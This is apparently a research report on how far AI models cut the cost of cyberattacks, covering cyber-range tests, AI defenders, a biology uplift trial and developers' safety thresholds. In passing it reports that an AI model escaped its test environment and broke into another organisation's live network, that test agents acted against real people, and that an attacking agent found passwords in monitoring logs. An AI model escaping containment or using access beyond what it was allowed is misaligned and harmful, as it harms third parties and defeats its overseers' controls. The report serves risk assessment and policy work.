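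The five hours in that headline presumably refers to an unusually fast run, since the median run took much longer. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $60 an hour, $168 pays for less than three hours of a penetration tester's time. If a tester could do the same job in a 40-hour week, GPT-6.2 Astra would cut the cost by a factor of about 14. This is only an illustration, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

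Zero Energy's machines ran software that automatically blocked suspicious activity, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the $168 may not cover all the intended work.

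Other differences from a real company probably made the attack harder. The network had no employees who might fall for a phishing email, and none of the old, forgotten systems that often give intruders a way in.

### What changes when defenders respond

Security software can stop an automated attack even without a person watching. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran NodeZero, a commercial tool that carries out test attacks by itself, against eight machines protected by Microsoft's Defender. In early trials, Defender restricted user accounts, cut machines off from the network and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal passwords and spread. Several runs in a row produced almost no results. Prinos and Brush work for the company that sells NodeZero, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

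These failures happened because alerts from previous runs had piled up, so Defender rated the machines as high-risk and reacted more strongly. The researchers solved this by clearing the alerts after every experiment, which a real attacker usually can't do. A failed attempt may therefore make the next one less likely to succeed. If so, the formula for cost per success gives too low a figure, because it assumes that attempts are independent. For example, an attacker whose chance of success starts at 50% and halves after every failure has a 29% chance of never succeeding, even with unlimited attempts.

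Real defenders miss many attacks, though. Prinos and Brush cite a study of eleven security products in which most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks. They also cite a four-year study of security teams that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of attacks with and without active defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked four simulated networks, first without opposition and then while AI agents defended them. The table shows the results when Opus 4.6 was also the defender.

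| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags with one machine defended, none with all defended |
| Larger, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 flags with one machine defended, none with all defended |
| Technology company | 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Health provider and government agency | Full control after about 48 hours, over several sessions | No machines in 6 hours 53 minutes |

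On the company network, the defender changed passwords and blocked the attacker's internet address, but left the default passwords on the monitoring system unchanged. The attacker got into that system, found the new passwords in its logs and still took over the network. The defence reduced the number of machines lost and made the attack take 2.9 times as long. When a smaller model defended the same network, it detected the attacker sooner but locked itself out, and the attacker again took 11 machines.

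The complete defences look less impressive on closer inspection. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would also have shut out the company's staff and customers. On the health and government network, the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. But the researchers ended that run after about seven hours, and the undefended attack had needed about 48. Even without a defender, the attacker had taken only three machines in its first session, which lasted about four hours.

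The defenders also had important advantages. They knew the network's layout and had its administrative passwords, and on the last two networks they started half an hour early. The comparisons on those two networks each used one defended run per defending model. The researchers' companies also sell security AI and cyber ranges. The results are good evidence that an active defender can slow or stop an attack, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

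Defenders slow down human attackers as well as AI agents, so slower attacks don't necessarily mean a smaller cost-reduction factor. If a person's attack costs $6,000 without defenders and an agent's costs $300, the factor is 20. If defenders triple both costs, to $18,000 and $900, the factor is still 20. It falls only if defenders raise the agent's cost by a larger multiple than the person's. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested only AI attackers, so their results can't show whether that happens.

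### A check from the biology laboratory

AI models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial that tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work themselves.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual misuse filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and everyone learned to use AI models before the random assignment.

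The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). If everyone attended every session, participants worked about 3,000 hours per completion with AI and 2,400 without, which gives a cost-reduction factor for labour of about 0.8. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate.

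There were some signs of a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. More AI users than non-users reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

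The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than people without AI, but were no more likely to request the right ones. During the study, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

The trial gives strong reason not to infer uplift from test scores when a person still has to do the work. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, AI improved novices' answers, but the study could not have shown whether those gains carry over to lab work, because participants never had to handle a pipette or keep cells alive. A cyber trial in which novices follow a chatbot's advice has a similar weakness, since they may misunderstand the advice or fail to notice that it is wrong.

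The biology result is much weaker evidence about agents that attack software. An agent can issue a command itself, read the error message and try again within seconds, whereas a laboratory novice may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed. In RAND's retest, agents solved challenges that almost no novice with a chatbot had completed, which shows how much this difference can matter. The biology result therefore sets no upper limit on what AI could save in a cyberattack.

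### Do cheaper attacks show up in the world?

If AI has made attacks much cheaper, there should be signs of it outside the laboratory, and some incidents fit. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes one from July 2026, in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. It also mentions reports from August that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in Asia. Booz Allen sells security services, and a few incidents can't show how far average costs have fallen. But they do show that agents can succeed against networks that weren't built for testing.

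Whitehouse's description of fast, large-scale intrusions through well-known weaknesses also fits the Amazon firewall campaign. Both suggest that AI has so far had the greatest effect on attacks where each attempt takes few resources and the attacker doesn't care which targets are breached.

Statistics on all attacks would be a better check on average savings, but they are hard to interpret:

| Measure | Why it may change even if attacks cost the same | Why it may hide cheaper attacks |
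|---|---|---|
| Number of reported incidents | New reporting rules or better detection | Defenders stop more attempts |
| Total ransom payments | A few very large payments | Fewer victims agree to pay |
| Time from disclosure of a flaw to its first known use | Better monitoring finds early attacks | Nobody notices the first attacks |

If the number of ransomware victims doubles, the share who pay falls from 40% to 20%, and the average ransom stays the same, total payments don't change. Someone who looked only at total payments would miss both the increase in victims and the fall in the share who pay.

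Attributing a change to AI is harder still. A victim can't tell from a stolen file whether a person or a model wrote the program that stole it. AI providers can see how customers use their own models, but not what people do with open-weight models on private machines. Investigators learned how VoidLink's developer worked only because they found an unprotected directory. A rise in attacks since 2024 could also come from new criminal groups, political conflict or more companies putting vulnerable systems online, and no one can observe how many attacks would have happened without AI.

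AI also saves defenders work, which makes it harder to tell how far attackers' savings in tests carry over to real attacks. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for weaknesses. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. According to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC also expect AI to help detect intrusions and automate the response. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that OpenAI is spending $1bn over six months on subsidised tools and support for organisations that can't afford them.

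Successful attacks can therefore stay level while AI makes each attempt much cheaper. Here is an invented example, in which attackers always spend $1 million a year:

| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Successes per year | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | $1,000 | 4% | 40 | $25,000 |
| Only attackers use AI | $250 | 4% | 160 | $6,250 |
| Attackers and defenders use AI | $250 | 1% | 40 | $25,000 |
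| Only defenders use AI | $1,000 | 1% | 10 | $100,000 |

Against defenders who use AI, attackers pay $100,000 per success without AI of their own and $25,000 with it, so the cost-reduction factor is still 4. Incident data would not show this reduction, because the number of successes is the same in the first and third rows. An organisation that hasn't improved its defences faces four times as many successful attacks as before (second row).

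### Are test results too high or too low?

Tests give attackers help that they would not have in practice. AISI's first two ranges gave them access to the network, and none of its ranges so far has had anyone to respond to an intrusion. Removing safeguards also saves the attacker work. The measured cost is therefore probably too low for someone who wants to enter one particular, closely watched network. If AI does little to overcome the obstacles missing from the tests, the measured factor by which AI reduces that cost is too high.

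But test setups also limit what models achieve. AISI uses simple agent software and expects that the models it tests would get further on the ranges with more than 100 million tokens. It also says that a person steering the agent could improve the results on Zero Energy. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent reached the internal network only when a person was steering it. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the version AISI tested in April, so even a recent result for a named model can be out of date.

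Safety precautions can widen the gap between tests and real attacks. AISI used to give test agents internet access because attackers would have it. After some agents acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on that access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These restrictions are sensible, but a criminal's agent would not face them.

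Tests on real software suggest that models' abilities extend beyond artificial exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Its successful runs were also substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming both models cost the same per token. The comparison leaves out failed runs, so it doesn't show how much the cost per success fell.

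A test can also overstate or understate the danger depending on how much choice the attacker has over targets. Suppose an agent costs $20 per attempt and can break into 5% of company networks. In a test on one well-defended network, it will probably fail. That result applies to a spy who needs that company's files, but a criminal who will take money from any company can keep trying others, at an average cost of about $400 per break-in (20 attempts at $20 each).

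## What role do cost figures play in current safety frameworks?

A developer's safety framework sets out how it will decide whether to release a model, which it has to do before anyone knows how the model will affect real attacks. Google's framework is the most useful for tracing the role of a cost figure, because Google adopted such a figure in February 2025, dropped it less than eight months later, and has published its verdicts on individual models.

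### An order of magnitude

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, included one for models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks. That threshold was based on who could attack and did not include cost.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defined a cyber threshold in terms of cost. A model would reach "Cyber uplift level 1" if it could significantly assist with high-impact attacks, "resulting in overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more", which means a cost-reduction factor of at least 10. This standard is demanding because it applies to overall cost, so a model that made only one step of an attack ten times cheaper would not meet it. Google had in mind fairly well-resourced attackers striking targets such as government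 bodies and critical infrastructure. It worried that attackers who spent less on each attack would attack more often.

"Cost/resource" does not specify what to count. Suppose an attack takes 20 people ten weeks, at $2,000 per person per week, and AI lets two people do it in the same time with $60,000 in model charges. Labour falls from 200 person-weeks to 20, a factor of 10, while spending falls from $400,000 to $100,000, a factor of 4. Whether the model has reached the threshold depends on which measure Google meant.

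Version 2 had a second cyber level, for models that could "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on organisations with limited security. Google did not quantify "drastically". It reasoned that people with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, but automation would make the attacks much cheaper.

Reaching either level had the same consequences. Google recommended that developers protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to the second of RAND's five security levels. Before general release, an internal governance body also had to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. Google did not recommend stronger security, partly because AI might also help defenders and partly because strict security slows research.

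### From cost to expected harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) replaced both cost-based levels with a single cyber threshold. It applies to a model that gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the wording and the baseline but raises the recommended security to "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

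When Google DeepMind announced version 3 of its safety framework, it said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, the company said the new method assesses real-world harm more directly than the old one, which looked mainly at a model's capability in isolation. It had conceded in version 2 that it was unclear how far its levels would translate into harm.

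A good argument for the change is that a large saving doesn't always cause much damage. Suppose one model makes a rare kind of sabotage ten times cheaper, and such attacks rise from one a decade to two, each causing $500 million in damage. That adds $50 million a year in expected harm. Another model makes ransomware attacks on hospitals only three times cheaper, but they rise from 100 a year to 200. At $10 million in damage each, that adds $1 billion a year. Under version 2, only the first model reaches the threshold. A harm threshold can also account for a novice who gains a new ability and so has no earlier cost to divide by.

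But the new threshold is much harder for anyone outside Google to check. If an independent laboratory had measured a factor of 12 across several high-impact attacks, it could have argued that the model met version 2's definition. Google could now reply that the extra harm would not be severe, and the framework gives no figure for severe harm, in dollars, deaths or anything else, that the laboratory could use to test that reply. Estimating expected harm also requires more guesses than estimating cost. The top of SaferAI's range for ransomware against small businesses was about 200 times the bottom.

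The definition has also become vaguer about the attacker. Google's threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies "low to medium resourced actors", but its cyber threshold doesn't specify any kind of attacker. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the industry's cyber thresholds in January 2026 and complained that readers often cannot tell whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert, which is true of Google's current wording.

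Poorly defended organisations no longer have a separate threshold either. A campaign like the one against 600 firewalls, where AI mostly made simple break-ins faster, might have counted under version 2's second level. It would now count only if the victims' losses added up to severe harm.

The fixed baseline is better for catching gradual change because it captures the whole fall in cost over a series of models. However, the release decision can use a different baseline. Once a model has reached the threshold, version 3.1 lets Google consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google could therefore conclude both that a model makes severe attacks much easier than they were before generative AI, and that releasing it adds little risk because a rival's model already does the same.

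### How Google judged Gemini 3 Pro

Google released its report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, two months after removing the cost figure from its framework. Google DeepMind still describes the overall aim of the tests in the report as estimating the "average amount of cost reduction" that attackers attempting high-impact attacks should expect from the model.

The main test used capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and staying hidden. Google had commissioned 50 of these challenges with an outside company and focused on the 12 hardest, which it set at the level of an experienced professional. Each tested one difficult task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The agent could run commands and scripts and search the web.

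Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved.

Google had expected this test to become too easy for models, so it also commissioned 13 harder challenges. These simulate whole attacks, in which the agent might have to explore a network, exploit a weakness, map what lies behind it and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

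The first result put the model over the alert threshold, the earlier warning level. Google's experts concluded from the second result, which the company called preliminary, that the model was still below the capability threshold. Google released the model and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

The tests were meant to inform an estimate of cost reduction, but Google published no such estimate, and the scores are not enough for anyone else to calculate one. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as a solution. This is a cautious way to detect a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show how much using that ability would cost.

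The 13 failed challenges are more informative. Even if Google allowed only ten attempts per challenge, the model failed all 130 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below about 2.3%. This is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks by itself.

A score of 0 out of 13 is weaker evidence that an attacker would save little. Suppose a model can do 90% of the work in each attack but always gets stuck on the rest. It would score 0 out of 13, yet someone who did the remaining 10% by hand would pay about a tenth of the original cost, provided the model was cheap to run. Under version 2, that could have been enough to reach the threshold. People do help stuck agents this way, as one participant did in the trial with pairs of penetration testers. To rule out a large saving, Google would have needed to know how much of each attack Gemini 3 Pro completed and how long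 a person would have taken to finish it.

Outside testers found that the model was faster than people on some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, though it still struggled with hard ones. This comes somewhat closer to measuring a saving, but Google's report does not give the times.

Google may well have an internal cost estimate, because it used its costing of past attacks to interpret the test results. If it had published the calculation, readers could have checked whether the conclusion depended on one doubtful assumption.

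### An alert that stays on

Google tests its models at intervals, so a model could cross a capability threshold between tests. Alert thresholds are meant to prevent this. Under the 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a safety buffer to cover the gaps between tests. Under version 3.1, Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses later versions that have improved enough to undermine the case for release.

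The faster an ability grows, the earlier the warning must come. If an ability doubles every five months and assessments are ten months apart, it can grow fourfold between assessments. An alert set at half the critical level would then be too late, because one model could fall just below the alert and a newer model could reach almost twice the critical level by the next assessment.

Google's cyber alert has been on since 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro first set it off. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro later set it off too. In response, Google looked more closely at the models and kept its safeguards running. But once every leading model sets off the alert, it no longer helps to tell them apart, and the decision depends on the harder tests and the experts' judgement.

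Version 3.1 allows Google to move an alert threshold if a model remains far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. This makes sense when a test has become too easy, but it also leaves less warning before a model reaches the critical level. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Google had a good reason to move the threshold or did so for convenience, because Google did not state what score triggers the alert in its account of the Gemini 3 Pro decision.

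Google's biology threshold shows how much a new definition can change a model's result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the capability threshold, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google then introduced version 3 of its framework, under which the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. Google DeepMind says the updated framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but anyone comparing the two results without knowing about the change would think the risk had fallen.

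### Gemini models since then

In a model card extract reproduced by ConductAtlas, Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and exceeded the alert threshold, but still did not provide enough uplift to reach the capability threshold.

Gemini 4 followed in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts on cyber threat models, the capability threshold, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and independent testing. For biology, it also assesses the model against a "tracked" level, a lower threshold that Google introduced in version 3.1 for significant but not severe harm. Google's framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks, so a model that made ordinary cybercrime much cheaper without adding severe harm would not reach any of its cyber thresholds.

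Google has also begun to control who can use its most capable cyber models. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of work on software vulnerabilities, and went first to vetted defenders through the Fairwind Program. Less than two weeks later, Google opened the model to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). Neither the restricted launch nor the benchmark score shows whether Carbon has reached the threshold. Google also applies safeguards to models that have not reached one, and the score is only a success rate.

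### What other developers look for

Most other developers' thresholds describe something a model can do. The table compares the main cyber thresholds in several frameworks, most of them from 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

| Developer | What would put a model over the threshold | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Making high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper overall | Cost |
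| Google, April 2026 | Enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale | Harm |
| Magic | Making certain attacks ten times cheaper | Cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Scale and ability |
| Meta, February 2025 | Breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help | Ability |
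| Amazon, February 2025 | Helping a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Skill |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No formal cyber threshold, but a commitment to investigate the risk | None |

Of these, only Magic's threshold and Google's abandoned one quantify the saving. OpenAI's relates to cost, because bottlenecks often need scarce and expensive labour, but it does not specify how far the cost has to fall. None of the developers in the table requires a particular saving in working time. Meta comes closest with a second threshold, for models that can find and exploit critical flaws in popular software before defenders can find and fix them. This threshold concerns elapsed time, which has no direct connection with hours of labour.

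Testing whether an AI agent can carry out an attack is easier than measuring how much money it saves the attacker, because the test doesn't require an estimate of what the attack would have cost without AI. If an agent takes over a well-protected test network, it has the ability, and that conclusion changes little whether a human expert would have charged $5,000 or $50,000 for the job.

Ability thresholds have two weaknesses that a cost threshold would avoid. They don't account for price, so a model that breaks into a network for $200 counts the same as one that needs $200,000 in computing, although far more criminals could afford the first. They can also miss a model that saves people a lot of work but can't finish anything alone. The hypothetical model that does 90% of every attack would not reach Meta's threshold as long as it needed a person for the rest.

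Amazon's threshold addresses the second weakness by including a person in its definition. Testing it properly would require a trial with moderately skilled people, but the trials so far have been too small to measure any but large effects with confidence. A company that relies on automated tests instead has to guess how much an agent's results would help such a person.

### An emerging consensus

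The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an "emerging industry consensus" on the core cyber thresholds and on how to test for them. It draws on discussions among experts from the Forum's member companies.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies begin with detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities and techniques the attacker would use, the steps in the attack chain and the estimated impact. Companies should then identify the steps where AI help would be necessary or would give the attacker a significant advantage, which may mean looking for bottlenecks in the operation. Rodriguez and colleagues did much the same when they priced the phases of famous attacks.

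A scenario with that much detail would specify most of what is needed to calculate a cost-reduction factor, including the task and the attacker's skill. It would still need a baseline, which could be a world without generative AI, as in Google's framework, or the best model already available. The same model may pass a threshold of a tenfold cost reduction against the first baseline but fall far short of it against the second.

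Agreement among the companies is useful because a safeguard at one developer achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another. Google says in its framework that its recommended security levels are effective only if the whole field adopts them. But the companies write these thresholds for themselves, and they may find it easier to agree on loose wording than on a number that could delay a release. A shared set of published scenarios that specify the attacker, baseline and estimated cost would let outsiders repeat the calculation for each new model.

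## How should a cost-reduction figure affect a capability threshold?

A cost-reduction factor measures what an attacker saves, but a capability threshold exists to limit what victims lose. To get from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. Cost limits who attacks, or how often.
2. AI lowers that cost.
3. As the cost falls, more people attack, or the same people attack more.
4. Better defences don't cancel out the increase.

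If all four are true, cheaper attacks cause more harm. Each premise holds for some attackers and fails for others.

### From cheaper attacks to more harm

There is some reason to think that cost is a limit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so attackers presumably run short of time and money before they run short of openings. A simple formula for criminals who attack for profit comes from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*:

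**value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit**

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so criminals concentrate on popular software. Suppose an attacker could make $1 from each of 10,000 users with an exploit that costs $50,000. The attack would lose $40,000. If AI makes the exploit ten times cheaper, the attack makes a profit of $5,000.

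The main objection, from Hughes and colleagues, is that technical work seldom holds criminals back. In the underground economy they describe, people buy ready-made tools or rent whole services, and growth depends on "boring" work such as administration and cashing out. Cost may not limit the richest attackers either. Carlini and colleagues assume that states attempting sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need. The premise therefore fits best for groups between these extremes, which know how to profit from a break-in but can't afford the experts to carry one out.

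AI may also lower costs other than the ones that limit attackers. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides fraud discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages. The two stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the money together had only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000, and the study concludes that its findings only partly support the idea that AI lowers barriers to crime. But forum posts show only what criminals discuss, and criminals may prefer not to describe how they collect their money. AI also seems to reduce some non-technical costs, since Hughes and colleagues found criminals using it to write the opening messages of scams.

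How many more attacks follow from a fall in cost depends on what economists call elasticity, written here as e:

**attacks afterwards = attacks before × (cost-reduction factor)^e**

If attacks become ten times cheaper and e is 1, there will be ten times as many. If e is 0.5, there will be about three times as many, and if e is 0, the number won't change. Nobody knows the right value for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks but that its exact effect on their frequency is unknown. Competition for the same victims and fear of arrest could each keep e low.

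The last premise is the most disputed. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that AI will eventually strengthen defences, but more slowly than it strengthens attacks. One reason is that attackers can fail and try again, while a hospital can't install a security fix that might shut down its equipment. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested this in contests where AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. When a defence counted only if it kept services running, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success rates was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, since a small study can miss a real difference, but it counts against the view that attackers always win.

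In another contest, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, an AI system found 77% of the flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An attacker may need only one of the 39% left unfixed. But most attacks take several steps, and defenders can detect the attacker at each one. A fix protects only the organisations that install it, so the same AI could make companies with well-run security safer while putting those that neglect it at greater risk.

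These uncertainties multiply. The table shows what a tenfold fall in cost could do to the number of successful attacks, under three invented sets of assumptions:

| How attackers respond | How defenders respond | Successful attacks compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | No improvement | 10 times as many |
| e = 0.5 | Halve the success rate | 1.6 times as many |
| e = 0.3 | Cut the success rate to a third | 0.7 times as many |

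### Ten times cheaper than what?

The starting cost of an attack helps determine which row is closest to the truth. Suppose 30 groups in the world could spend $1 million on one attack, and 600 could spend $100,000. If AI reduces the cost from $1 million to $100,000, twenty times as many groups can afford the attack. But if the attack cost $500 before AI, almost any criminal could already afford it, so reducing the cost to $50 would make it affordable to hardly anyone new.

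Existing attackers could still use the savings to attack more often. That matters if a lack of money was limiting them, and it can matter a lot if there are many targets with little money. An attack that brings in $200 on average loses money if it costs $500 but is profitable at $50. If the speed at which attackers could launder the proceeds was limiting them, they would keep an extra $450 per attack instead of attacking more often.

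RAND's operational capacity levels are a convenient way to express absolute cost, because they combine budget with skill and time. RAND defines them as follows:

| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
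| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The budget limits rise by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100 from one level to the next, so a tenfold saving can bring a $10 million operation within an OC3 budget, while a $1 million operation that falls to $100,000 is still too expensive for OC2. The second saving is just as important, because RAND describes the levels as points on a continuum, and many groups within OC3 have far less than $1 million to spend.

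Lowering an attack's cost doesn't give attackers the non-financial resources that a higher level includes. OC4 attackers have state help, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. If an operation depends on these, a criminal group can't carry it out even if AI cuts its cost to $1 million. Anyone who uses the scale for a threshold should say what the attacker still needs besides money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assigns an attacker level to each of its nine risk models, from phishing at OC1 to espionage at OC5, so readers can tell from its results which kind of attacker gains.

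### Three ways to write a threshold

A developer could base a threshold on a ratio, on an absolute cost or team size, or on expected harm.

| Threshold | Can evaluators measure it? | How closely does it follow harm? | How could a developer stay below it unfairly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks become ten times cheaper | Only if there is a usable baseline | Loosely, because it ignores the starting price | Use a baseline that already includes strong AI, or test attacks where AI helps least |
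| One capable person can carry out the attack for $10,000 | Yes, if an agent can do it alone; otherwise evaluators need trials with people | More closely, because it shows who can afford the attack | Choose an unusually hard target, or stop the agent too early |
| The model adds $1 billion a year in expected damage | Not reliably | Directly | Lower any of a large number of uncertain estimates |

A cost ratio also leaves out what the attacker gains, so a threshold based only on cost reduction would miss attacks that AI makes more expensive but more profitable. Carlini and colleagues compared language models with a conventional tool for finding passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so AI made the search at least 40 times more expensive. But a model found twice as many passwords, with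 far fewer false positives. The researchers calculated that using a model would pay off if each password was worth more than 40 cents.

An absolute threshold works even when nobody could do the task without AI, so that there is no earlier cost from which to calculate a ratio. But many attacks already cost less than $10,000 without AI, so the threshold should apply only to attacks that cost more than that without it. This condition is easier to check than a ratio because evaluators only have to show that the old cost was above $10,000, not whether it was $50,000 or $500,000.

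A team-size threshold can work in the same way. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) ask whether AI lets a technical person without security training perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up. This measures a change in who can attack, and it doesn't require putting a price on anyone's time. But it doesn't measure how many people gain that ability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is still an open question how to treat uplift that adds up across many novices, compared with uplift that helps one attacker carry out an enormous attack.

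People ultimately care about expected harm, and it can be used to compare cyberattacks with other dangers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The paper suggests that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one part of the risk so that none can easily steer the total.

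Researchers disagree about whether thresholds should contain numbers. Jackson and colleagues want numerical thresholds so that developers know when they are getting close to one. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where American rules require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. They also argue that a numerical prediction is easier to prove wrong than one that uses a word like "significantly". Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they thought a number would imply more rigour than current methods can provide. Their caution is reasonable for expected harm, because AI risk has very few accident records while aviation has decades of them. It is less convincing for cost, which evaluators can measure directly when an agent does the whole job.

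Koessler and colleagues recommend using estimates of harm to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. An absolute cost fits this approach well. Suppose a risk model suggests that a certain kind of sabotage becomes intolerably likely once 600 groups can afford it, and 600 groups can spend $100,000. The threshold is then $100,000. The estimate behind it may be badly wrong, but the developer sets the threshold before testing a model and can't adjust it to suit the result.

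### A factor of 4, with a wide range

Suppose a developer's threshold is a cost-reduction factor of 10, and its best estimate for a new model is a median of 4 with a 90% range from 1.3 to 12. The median is well below the threshold, which suggests that the model passes, but the range extends above it. The developer can use the estimate to calculate the probability that the true factor exceeds 10.

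A lognormal distribution suits this kind of estimate. It means that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve, so the factor is as likely to be more than double the median as it is to be less than half. The width of the curve, σ, comes from the 90% range, which spans 3.29 standard deviations:

**σ = ln(12 ÷ 1.3) ÷ 3.29 = 0.68**

The threshold is then (ln 10 − ln 4) ÷ 0.68, or about 1.36, standard deviations above the median. A bell curve has about 9% of its area beyond that point. If AI progress doubles the median and the relative uncertainty stays the same, the chance rises quickly:

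| Median factor | Chance that the true factor is at least 10 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9% |
| 8 | 37% |
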